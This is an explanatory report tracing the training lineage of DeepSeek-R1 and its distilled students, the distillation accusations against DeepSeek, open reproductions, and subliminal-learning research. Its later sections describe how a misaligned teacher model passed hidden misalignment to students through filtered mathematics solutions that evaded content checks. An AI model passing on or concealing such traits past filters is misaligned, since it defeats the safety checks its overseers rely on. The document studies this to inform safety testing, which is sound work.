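Ji and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter student with GRPO on mathematics problems in two stages, with harder problems and longer responses in the second. Its AIME score rose from 28.9 to 42.3 percent, which closed about half of the gap to the 7-billion-parameter student, and its MATH-500 score rose from 83.9 to 89.5 percent. Its programming score hardly changed, because this run included no programming problems. A separate run that mixed mathematics and code improved both the mathematics and programming scores.

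The finished R1 influenced this training even though the model never trained on R1's text. Ji and colleagues measured each problem's difficulty by having three of the students and R1 attempt it several times, and they discarded every problem R1 never solved. They found that training worked best on problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved sometimes but not always, as expected from GRPO's arithmetic.

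### Two developers in one model

Each student is an Alibaba or Meta model fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek. Its training data therefore includes the data used to train the original model, some of which other language models had written or selected.

According to its technical report on Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba used an earlier model, Qwen2-Math-Instruct, to generate large amounts of mathematical text for pretraining. Its report on the general Qwen2.5 models also describes synthetic pretraining data. So all four Qwen students had already been trained partly on text generated by Alibaba's models before DeepSeek trained them.

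According to Meta's report on the Llama 3 models, Meta had Llama 2 judge the quality of web documents, then used those judgments to train the classifiers that select pretraining text. Meta lists more than 25 million synthetic examples in the fine-tuning data for Llama 3.3, the starting point of the largest student. That is about 30 times as many examples as DeepSeek added.

This makes it hard to tell what a student learned from DeepSeek. Suppose the 7-billion-parameter student solves a geometry problem with an unusual trick. It may have copied the trick from one of Dev2's solutions, or Qwen2.5-Math may have learned it from synthetic text and only needed DeepSeek's examples to use it in a longer argument.

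Results from small training sets suggest that the starting models contribute a lot. In a table of results for Open Thoughts' *OpenThinker-32B*, LIMO-32B scores 56.7 percent on the 2024 AIME after training on only 800 examples. It started from the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, the model on which DeepSeek got 47.0 percent from 10,000 steps of RL. Eight hundred examples can hardly have taught LIMO-32B much new mathematics, so most of what it needed was probably already in Alibaba's weights. DeepSeek's student scored 20 points higher than LIMO-32B in the same table, so its much larger training set may also have contributed.

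DeepSeek released its models under the permissive MIT License, but it notes on the model card that the Qwen students are derived from models licensed under Apache 2.0 and the Llama students from models under Meta's own licences.

### Datasets made from the finished R1

When DeepSeek released R1, it permitted users to train other models on R1's outputs, including text from DeepSeek's paid service. Other groups soon published datasets of R1's reasoning, and the teacher for these was the finished R1. Hariri and colleagues describe several of these datasets.

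| Dataset | Approximate size | Check on the responses | Models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | Exact match for mathematics, unit tests for code | Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | Answer checks | OpenThinker-32B |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 220,000 | A mathematics checker, with a model as judge for 12 percent | A model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
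| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 350,000 | Verified answers in mathematics, code and science | OpenR1-Distill-7B, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B |

The filters resemble DeepSeek's and share some of their weaknesses, but anyone can read these examples and look for errors.

OpenThinker-32B is the most useful comparison with DeepSeek's own students. Open Thoughts, a project involving researchers from Stanford and Berkeley, trained it on 114,000 examples, about a seventh of the number DeepSeek used. Open Thoughts then used its own open-source software to test both OpenThinker-32B and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student.

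| Test (percent) | DeepSeek's 32B student | OpenThinker-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 76.7 | 66.0 |
| AIME 2025, first exam | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| MATH-500 | 89.4 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.6 | 61.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, version 2 | 71.2 | 68.9 |

Ji and colleagues write that OpenThinker matches or even surpasses DeepSeek's student. In these figures, it does so on MATH-500 and GPQA and nearly does on two other tests, but it solves about three fewer problems on the 2024 AIME. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because OpenThinker started from the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek's student started from the base version.

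The table is also an outside retest of DeepSeek's student. DeepSeek reports 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, 94.3 on MATH-500 and 62.1 on GPQA. Open Thoughts measured one score about four points higher and the other two between four and five points lower. Prompts and answer checkers affect the results, so both sets of numbers could be right, and a gap of a few points between scores from different laboratories means little.

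R1's influence also spread when other developers reused the students' weights. Hariri and colleagues list Light-R1, whose developers applied RL to some of the DeepSeek students, and FuseO1, whose developers merged the weights of the 32-billion-parameter student with those of QwQ-32B-Preview and Sky-T1, a reasoning model that had been trained on QwQ-32B-Preview's outputs. FuseO1 therefore descends from several models through its weights, and from even more through training data.

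Later datasets in these projects don't always use R1's outputs. For OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million examples, Open Thoughts replaced R1 with QwQ-32B as the model that writes the reasoning. Someone could wrongly assume from the project's name that R1 was still the teacher, just as many readers misidentified the teacher of DeepSeek's students.

### Reuse in later DeepSeek models

In May 2025, DeepSeek released an updated R1, called R1-0528, and a new student made by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base on the update's chains of thought. The finished R1-0528 may well have written them this time, but DeepSeek had used similar wording for the first six students, and the model card doesn't describe how it made the examples. The card attributes R1-0528's better reasoning to more computing and improved algorithms.

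According to the model card for V3.1, released that August, DeepSeek trained the original V3 base checkpoint on about 840 billion more tokens so that it could handle longer documents. The card doesn't identify the models that wrote the reasoning examples for the later training.

The V3.2 report from the end of 2025 gives a clearer account. DeepSeek used large amounts of RL to train a separate specialist for each of several areas, such as mathematics, programming and search, then used the specialists to generate the training data for the final model. It had used a similar method for V3, with its expert models, and for R1, with Dev2. DeepSeek reports that a model trained on the specialists' data performs only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further RL removes the difference. The small gap between Dev3 and R1 on reasoning tests makes this plausible.

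DeepSeek disclosed less about the training text for V3.2 than for R1. The V3.2 report explains which kind of model wrote the data more clearly than the V3 report does. But it has nothing like the R1 supplement's printed training examples or its table of examples and average lengths by subject. DeepSeek published those details about R1 eight months after releasing the model, so its first report on a model doesn't always contain everything it eventually discloses.

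### Grading the link from the 800,000 examples to the students

The starting models and the six students are *released*. The training settings and training text are *described with numbers*, except for three examples of the text, which are printed. Open Thoughts marks the dataset as "800k (closed)" in its table.

Outsiders have a good way to check which model each student started from. A student has the same architecture as its starting model, so anyone can compare the two sets of weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a close match would confirm that the student began as the stated Qwen or Llama model. DeepSeek made small changes to the models' configurations and tokenizers, but these wouldn't hide the similarity.

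Outsiders could run a small test of the data using the three printed examples, out of 804,745 in total. For instance, they could measure how much more probable the underwater poem and its reasoning are under a student than under its starting model, then repeat this with similar text that DeepSeek didn't use. A much larger increase for the poem would suggest that the student had trained on it.

OpenThinker-32B's link to R1 is much closer to being verifiable, because R1's weights, the code for generating the data, the 114,000 examples, and the student's starting and final weights are all public. Another team could repeat the fine-tuning and compare the result with the released model. It could also give R1 the same problems and check whether the new responses resemble the published ones. Neither check is possible for DeepSeek's students, because the 800,000 examples and the model that generated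 most of them remain private.

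## Whether outputs of other companies' models entered the chain

DeepSeek keeps the 800,000 fine-tuning examples private, so nobody outside the company can search them for text from OpenAI's or other companies' models. Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it suspected DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models, and other US companies and agencies have since made their own accusations.

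Three claims get confused in this dispute. The first is that V3-Base learned from AI-written text on the web, which DeepSeek admits in the supplement. The second is that DeepSeek deliberately used another company's outputs in R1's post-training, meaning the SFT and RL that followed pretraining. The third is that it did this for later models. Each claim needs its own evidence. V3-Base could train on a web page containing a ChatGPT answer even if nobody at DeepSeek had an OpenAI account, and an answer Claude gave in 2026 can't have been in the training data of a model released in January 2025.

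Yusuf Mahmood, who has written on AI policy for the America First Policy Institute, told a US House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek created R1 through a distillation attack. He added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve R1. But neither in the two preprints nor in the supplement does DeepSeek report using another company's outputs in post-training. The closest it comes is its admission about web pages, which concerns pretraining.

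### Accusations about R1

Sherry collected the first accusations in *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work*, published in Inc. magazine in January 2025. OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence pointing to distillation by DeepSeek, but wouldn't give details. It was more cautious with Inc., saying it was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share more as it learned more. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence".

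Bloomberg published the most specific report. In the autumn of 2024, security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, noticed a group transferring large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. The researchers believed the group was connected to DeepSeek.

This timing fits V3 at least as well as R1. DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, and may have trained R1 only after that, so answers collected in the autumn would have been ready in time for V3's SFT set. They could still have reached R1, because DeepSeek reused parts of that set for R1's general examples. OpenAI could tell from its logs which answers its servers sent, but not what the recipients did with them. To prove that the answers were used in training, someone would have to match the logs against DeepSeek's training data, and the companies have published neither.

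Twenty months later, the US government accused DeepSeek directly. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA write that DeepSeek has run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. They list twelve US models from which they say DeepSeek distilled data between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models".

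Most of the models on that list came out after the original R1, so they could not have helped train it. These are Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1, two versions of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, which is also after the period the agencies give. The agencies may be using "R1" and "V3" to cover later versions, such as R1-0528 from May 2025 and V3.1 from that August. But Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* repeats the claim and identifies R1 as the model released in early 2025. For that model, the claim can't be true of any Claude, Gemini or Grok model on the list.

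The other four entries are GPT-4, GPT-4o, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI didn't sell models under the last two names. It released GPT-4o mini in July 2024 and its first "nano" model in April 2025, after the original R1 came out. So only two or three of the four could have contributed to the original R1, and none of those was trained to write long chains of reasoning, as o1 was.

The skills that the agencies list also don't match most of R1's training text. They include legal work, creative writing, answering questions, acting as an assistant, and "writing using CoT (chain of thought) drafts". Mathematics isn't on the list, although mathematics and code make up about 92 percent of the tokens in R1's final fine-tuning set. The listed skills are closer to the general examples, which make up about 6 percent. "Writing using CoT drafts" would fairly describe the printed poem, which has a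 plan followed by two stanzas. DeepSeek says V3 generated the reasoning in such examples, and nothing published contradicts this.

The agencies may have better evidence than they released. In the passage on DeepSeek, they don't give the number of requests, show sample outputs or explain how they connected the data to a particular model. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost.

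### DeepSeek's denial and its scope

DeepSeek's researchers responded to the accusation during peer review at *Nature*. According to Scientific American, they told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. This statement is a better guide to what DeepSeek denied than the article's broader opening summary, which says that R1's success did not depend on training on its rivals' outputs.

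If the statement is true, it covers the most important part of R1's training text, because the reasoning examples account for about 94 percent of the tokens. It doesn't cover the general examples, and it concerns only OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's, Google's or Alibaba's. It also doesn't rule out the use of another company's model to judge answers or write problems. If V3's SFT set contained GPT-4o's answers to writing requests and DeepSeek reused some of them for R1, the denial would still be true as worded. DeepSeek hasn't named the model that rewrote some of the cold-start responses.

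DeepSeek's denial may have been narrow because it was answering the press reports of January 2025, which were mostly about whether R1 had copied o1's reasoning. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is fair, but a publication can prove little without its data. On the scale used for the other links, the sources of R1's post-training data are *described in words*, and outsiders can't check that the description is complete.

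China's government has also responded, though not about R1 in particular. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the agencies' accusations groundless and said that developers around the world, including US companies, use distillation. Engadget gives some support for the second point, noting that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company xAI. But even if the practice is common, that doesn't show whether DeepSeek trained R1 on other companies' outputs.

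Accusers disagree about what kind of wrong this would be. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, calls it theft in its title. Toner (2026), in expert testimony to a US Senate committee, says the conduct that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reported breached their terms of service, a contractual violation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Text that DeepSeek crawled from other people's web pages is a different case, because DeepSeek could have collected it without being a customer.

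### Accusations about later models

OpenAI raised the subject again in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free ride" on US laboratories, according to *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Bloomberg says these efforts were meant to train the next generation of R1, so the memo is mainly about models that came after the original. OpenAI said an internal review had linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

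Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers there. It attributed another 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, two other Chinese developers, so DeepSeek's share of the total was about 1 percent. A small number of exchanges can still matter if a developer chooses them well, and 150,000 is nearly a fifth of the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set.

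Anthropic lists three kinds of requests. Some sought reasoning on a wide range of tasks. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which would make it a reward model for another developer's RL. The rest asked for politically safe versions of answers to sensitive questions. If DeepSeek used the grades in training, Claude would be part of a DeepSeek model's data lineage even if none of its text appeared in the training set. V3 is part of R1's lineage in the same way, through its judgments.

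Anthropic doesn't mention R1 or say when the exchanges took place. It also hasn't published the logs, so readers have to trust its attribution. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips. Their accounts may still be true, but outsiders can't check them any better than they can check DeepSeek's.

On October 28, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful released model. A Reuters summary in The Indian Express identifies the DeepSeek model as V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade launched on October 17. The Information cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. None of the three companies immediately replied to Reuters.

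DeepSeek had time to train the upgrade on Astra's outputs, but not much. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about six weeks before the upgrade launched. That would be enough time for some further fine-tuning of an existing model, but probably not for training a new one from scratch.

OpenAI's published evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek used outputs from GPT-6 Astra. In a post of September 30, OpenAI described a campaign that began on July 1 and ended by July 28, with 16,000 requests over two days near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI traced a significant part of the campaign to people linked to Moonshot. The report doesn't mention any link to DeepSeek, and the campaign ended before Astra's release. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has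 independently published server logs, account records or training data for the Astra allegations.

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese researchers and companies had openly described using US models to answer questions, write code and solve problems for training data. These documents are better evidence than an anonymous source, since anyone can look up a paper or patent. They show that the practice is common in China, which makes the accusations against DeepSeek more plausible, but they don't show how any DeepSeek model was made.

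### Could DeepSeek have copied o1's reasoning?

R1's defenders often point out that OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought and showed users only a summary, so DeepSeek couldn't have built its 600,000 reasoning examples by sending problems to o1 and saving the reasoning.

This is a good argument that DeepSeek did not copy o1's reasoning directly, but a weaker one against other uses of OpenAI's models. o1's final answers were visible, so DeepSeek could have used them as reference answers in RL, which only needs an answer to check the model's output against. GPT-4o's responses had no hidden part. Some other companies also showed their models' reasoning. Alibaba released the weights of QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024, two months before R1, so anyone could download it and collect its full chains of thought.

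A model can also write out reasoning for an answer it has been given. Anthropic reports that some of the requests it attributes to DeepSeek asked Claude to do this. The resulting text would be a reconstruction, not a record of how the model reached the answer. It would also probably not include false starts, whereas the printed mathematics example from R1's training set includes one. But Anthropic's report concerns Claude, not o1, and doesn't date the requests, so they are not evidence about R1's training.

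R1-Zero is the better reason to doubt that DeepSeek copied o1. Its weights are public, and it scored higher on AIME 2024 than the early version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with. DeepSeek therefore had its own source of long, correct reasoning by January 2025. It had little need for o1's reasoning unless it had secretly fine-tuned R1-Zero on someone else's examples first, which the released weights can't rule out.

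### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that the model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. Lucas Beyer, an AI researcher, asked it eight times which model it was and posted the results. It answered ChatGPT five times and DeepSeek-V3 three times. With so few trials, the true rate of ChatGPT answers could be anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent. The test also didn't cover R1 itself, though V3 generated some of R1's training data.

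Fine-tuning data can teach a model the wrong name, as when one of DeepSeek's student models called itself DeepSeek-R1. A model could also pick up the name "ChatGPT" from web pages. By 2024 the name was all over the web, in copied conversations, text extracted from screenshots, and articles that begin with a quotation from the chatbot. A model trained on those pages could learn that an AI assistant usually introduces itself as ChatGPT.

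Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence:

odds after = odds before × P(E | copied) / P(E | not copied)

Here E is the model calling itself ChatGPT. Suppose a model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs has a 90 percent chance of doing this at least sometimes, and a model whose training data only included web pages about ChatGPT has a 60 percent chance. The ratio is 1.5, so someone who started with even odds that the model was fine-tuned on ChatGPT's outputs should move to odds of 3 to 2, or a 60 percent probability. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a modest ratio, because web pages about ChatGPT could also explain the behavior. A developer that copied on purpose would also have good reason to delete the word "ChatGPT" from its data, which lowers the first probability.

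### Evidence from writing style

Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, looked for similarities in style. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers to assign texts to OpenAI's models, Claude, Gemini or Llama. They accepted a result only if all three classifiers agreed. The method assigned 74.2 percent of R1's texts to OpenAI.

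The classifiers couldn't label a text as DeepSeek's because DeepSeek wasn't one of the four families. They could only disagree with one another or choose the nearest family. A match with OpenAI therefore shows only that R1's texts were closer to OpenAI's style than to the other three, and the two could still be easy to tell apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun, Yida Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to choose among ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. It identified the right model for 97.1 percent of new texts, where guessing would give 20 percent. They tested V3 rather than R1, but V3's style was evidently distinct from ChatGPT's.

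A more serious problem is that Copyleaks' method missed a model whose developer openly used OpenAI's outputs. The classifiers almost never agreed on a family for Microsoft's phi-4, which Copyleaks took as a sign that Microsoft had trained it independently. But Microsoft states in its report that it trained phi-4 largely on synthetic data, and it calls GPT-4o the model's teacher. If heavy use of OpenAI's text can leave no match, a match is not a reliable sign of such use.

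R1's similarity to OpenAI's models could also have come from the ChatGPT answers in V3-Base's pretraining text, or from R1's final RL stage. In that stage, DeepSeek rewarded answers that V3 would prefer, using a judging prompt with the same wording as the one in a benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo. Models trained toward similar preferences could end up with similar styles even if their developers shared no text.

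A stronger test would look for specific content instead of style. For example, if OpenAI had records of unusual mistakes in answers it sent to suspected accounts, it could check whether R1 repeats those mistakes more often than unrelated models do. OpenAI has not published such a test.

### Open reproductions of R1-Zero and R1

If R1's published recipe works for other teams, DeepSeek had less need to copy. Several groups began testing this within weeks of the release.

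Hugging Face's Open-R1 is the most ambitious attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's work. Ji and colleagues describe three planned steps: reproducing the distilled students, then R1-Zero's RL, then the full pipeline. The best-known result, OpenR1-Distill-7B, comes from the first step and roughly matches DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student. But it was trained on R1's responses, which could have passed on anything R1 had learned from another company's outputs. It therefore can't show that R1 could have been made without those outputs.

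Runs that skip SFT and start with RL are more informative. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, a project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, both started from Qwen2.5-32B, the model DeepSeek used for a small-scale test of R1-Zero's method. *Magistral* (2025) describes a similar run by the French company Mistral on its own model, Mistral Medium 3, and reports using no reasoning examples from other models.

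| Model | Starting model | Training | AIME 2024 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | RL on mathematics, code and science | 47.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | RL on about 129,000 problems | 48.1 |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | RL on about 17,000 mathematics problems | 50 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | RL on 40,000 mathematics problems | 43.1 |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT on 350,000 responses from R1 | 52.7 |
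| Magistral Medium | Mistral Medium 3 | RL only | 73.6 |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL only | 77.9 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO matched DeepSeek's result from the same starting model in fewer training steps, which is good evidence that DeepSeek's account of that experiment is accurate. But DeepSeek's published description wasn't enough by itself to reproduce the result. The DAPO team reached only 30 percent with ordinary GRPO and had to change the algorithm to reach 50 percent, and Open-Reasoner-Zero used PPO instead of GRPO.

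Smaller projects found the same basic effect. Ji and colleagues list SimpleRL-Reason, which applied PPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only 8,000 problems, and TinyZero, which spent less than $30 training a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to correct itself on arithmetic and logic puzzles. DeepScaleR also scored high for a tiny model, but its result is less relevant because it started from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, which had already learned from DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

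Most of these scores are far below R1-Zero's 77.9 percent, but Magistral Medium came within about four points of it. RL added almost 47 points to the 26.8 percent that Mistral Medium 3 had scored. This result is the best evidence here that RL can produce reasoning of R1-Zero's quality without copied chains of thought, though Mistral hasn't released Magistral Medium's weights or training data.

### What the reproductions prove

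Lewis Tunstall, the *Nature* referee from Hugging Face, told *Scientific American* that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't trained on OpenAI's examples. But he said other laboratories' replication attempts suggest that DeepSeek's recipe is probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. He considers it "fairly clear" that pure RL can lead to very high performance.

His inference largely removes an argument that DeepSeek copied. In January 2025, many people suspected DeepSeek because they thought a company of its size was much less likely to produce a model as good as R1 without copying. If the chances were 90 percent with copying and 10 percent without, then by Bayes' rule R1's quality would multiply the odds of copying by 9. If the reproductions raise the second figure to 80 percent, the factor falls to about 1.1, and R1's quality is hardly evidence of copying.

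The reproductions can at most return the odds that other companies' outputs were used to where they were before anyone considered R1's quality. They can't lower them further, because a company with a working recipe might still use a competitor's outputs to save time or to improve its model's writing. The reproductions also test only the part of the recipe that produces reasoning, so they don't show where R1's general examples came from. DeepSeek's denial doesn't cover those examples either.

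The choice of starting model weakens the inference further. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 partly on synthetic text that it hasn't released, so a run that starts from Qwen may depend on reasoning the model learned earlier, possibly from other companies' models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

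The US agencies also accuse Alibaba of distilling American models, but they date this to late 2025, more than a year after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. The accusation therefore doesn't apply to the base models these projects used.

A cleaner test would start from a base model whose whole pretraining text is public and contains no AI-written reasoning. OLMo-3's text is public, but its developers added such reasoning before RL. V3-Base's text is private and may also contain some. Repeating R1-Zero's run on V3-Base could show that the recipe works on the model DeepSeek used, but it would not remove whatever V3-Base had learned from the OpenAI answers in its web crawl.

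## What outsiders can test, and why safety claims depend on it

Anyone with enough hardware can download R1, ask it for harmful advice and count the unsafe answers. This shows how the model behaves on those questions, regardless of how DeepSeek trained it. To find out where an unsafe behavior came from, or which other models are likely to share it, testers also need to know the model's lineage.

Suppose R1 gives dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. Testers can narrow down the source by asking R1 and the other released models in its family the same questions. If V3-Base learned the mistake from web pages, DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero will probably make it too. If it came from the 800,000 fine-tuning examples, the six students may share it, even though they started from other companies' models. If it first appeared in the final RL stage, R1 may be the only one that makes it.

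Lineage also matters because a filter removes only what it checks for. DeepSeek filtered Dev2's responses for correct answers and readable text, but research on subliminal learning shows that a model can sometimes pass a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait.

### How subliminal learning works

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published a later version in *Nature* in 2026. In their best-known experiment, they told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

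The researchers also transmitted traits through computer code and chains of thought. The chains of thought came from a teacher model they had made misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful or hostile answers. They kept only correct solutions to mathematics problems and removed any that looked misaligned, yet the student still picked up some of the teacher's misalignment. DeepSeek's check for correct answers would not have prevented this either.

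*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download. Each teacher generated 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers kept 10,000 for fine-tuning. They trained a control student on sequences from a model with no special instructions. The effect appeared clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, less strongly in Google's Gemma3-4B and hardly at all in Mistral's Ministral-8B.

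In a test with politicians, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for a control student. But the effect was unreliable, since Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did.

Such traits can be hard to find in the training data. A simple classifier could barely tell the trait-carrying sequences from the control sequences, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even if DeepSeek published all 804,745 examples, reading them might not reveal every trait they could pass on.

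### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theoretical result for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how the model's outputs on some unrelated text depend on its weights. The teacher's outputs on that text then differ from the original model's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

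Δ_S ∝ JᵀJΔ_T, so Δ_S · Δ_T ∝ ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The last expression can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it usually moves closer.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on another model's outputs can transmit a trait. The model outputs the number a + b, and its preference for owls equals b. Both weights start at 0. Raising b to 1 creates a teacher with a preference for owls and also changes its output from 0 to 1. A student that starts from (0, 0) and trains only to output 1 raises both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5), so it gains a preference for owls even though it was trained only on a number.

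A student with a different internal arrangement might output a − b instead. The same training would take it to (0.5, −0.5) and reduce its preference for owls. The proof covers only one small step on the teacher's exact outputs, whereas real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps on sampled text.

Experiments mostly support the importance of the teacher and student starting from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats named cats 1.2 percent of the time, down from 2.0 percent before training.

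A shared start isn't strictly necessary, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models, using small Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97 percent of the students came to favor the target animal more than any control student did. Among those students, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and were pretrained on their data in a different order, only 19 percent of students beat every control, and their median increase was 0.8 points. A few still showed large increases, up to 61.1 points.

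### Could this have happened in R1?

DeepSeek made Dev1, and later Dev3, by fine-tuning V3-Base on text from R1-Zero, Dev2 and DeepSeek-V3, which all descend from V3-Base. Subliminal learning is strongest under this condition, when the model that generates the text and the model trained on it share a base model. The condition doesn't hold for any text that DeepSeek reused from V2.5, which has a different base model.

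No published result shows that R1 acquired a trait through subliminal learning. Most of R1's resemblance to its teachers has a simpler explanation, which is that the training text displays their way of reasoning. Subliminal learning matters for traits that the text doesn't display, such as a teacher's tendency to help with crimes when the text contains only its mathematics solutions.

The method of fine-tuning may also matter. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size is called its rank. Qwen's preference for wolves reached 50.4 percent at rank 32 but only 10.3 percent at rank 512, close to the original 8.9 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

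DeepSeek describes ordinary SFT and doesn't mention LoRA, so this result would make transfer into R1 less likely. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. V3-Base has about 4,000 times as many, so neither study settles what would happen there.

Nief and colleagues also found that changing the prompt can hide the trait. When they removed the system prompt used in fine-tuning, the wolf preference at rank 32 fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent. A safety test whose instructions differ from those used in training could therefore miss a trait that ordinary users would encounter.

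The Qwen and Llama students don't share a starting model with Dev2 or V3, so hidden transfer to them is less likely, but it can't be ruled out. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the training requests cover a broad range of subjects. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples are much broader than lists of numbers.

Outsiders could test whether a trait can pass from R1-Zero to V3-Base through filtered solutions. They could instruct R1-Zero to love owls, have it solve 10,000 mathematics problems, remove every solution that is wrong or mentions an animal, and fine-tune V3-Base on the rest. A second copy of V3-Base, trained on solutions from an uninstructed R1-Zero, would serve as the control. Three passes over the data would take about 33 GPU-hours per copy, assuming solutions of the same average length as DeepSeek's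 mathematics examples and the training speed of V3-Base's pretraining. However, training the model at all requires a large cluster. If the first copy preferred owls more than the control did, that would show that such transfer can happen in this model family, but not that it happened when DeepSeek trained R1.

### Safety tests along the chain

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* compares the safety of V3 and R1 but reports no safety results for R1-Zero, Dev1, Dev2, Dev3 or the students. Without the filter on DeepSeek's chat service, V3 and R1 score within about two points of each other on five of six public benchmarks. On the sixth, HarmBench, which collects requests for harmful content, V3 scores 67.0 and R1 only 35.0 (higher is safer).

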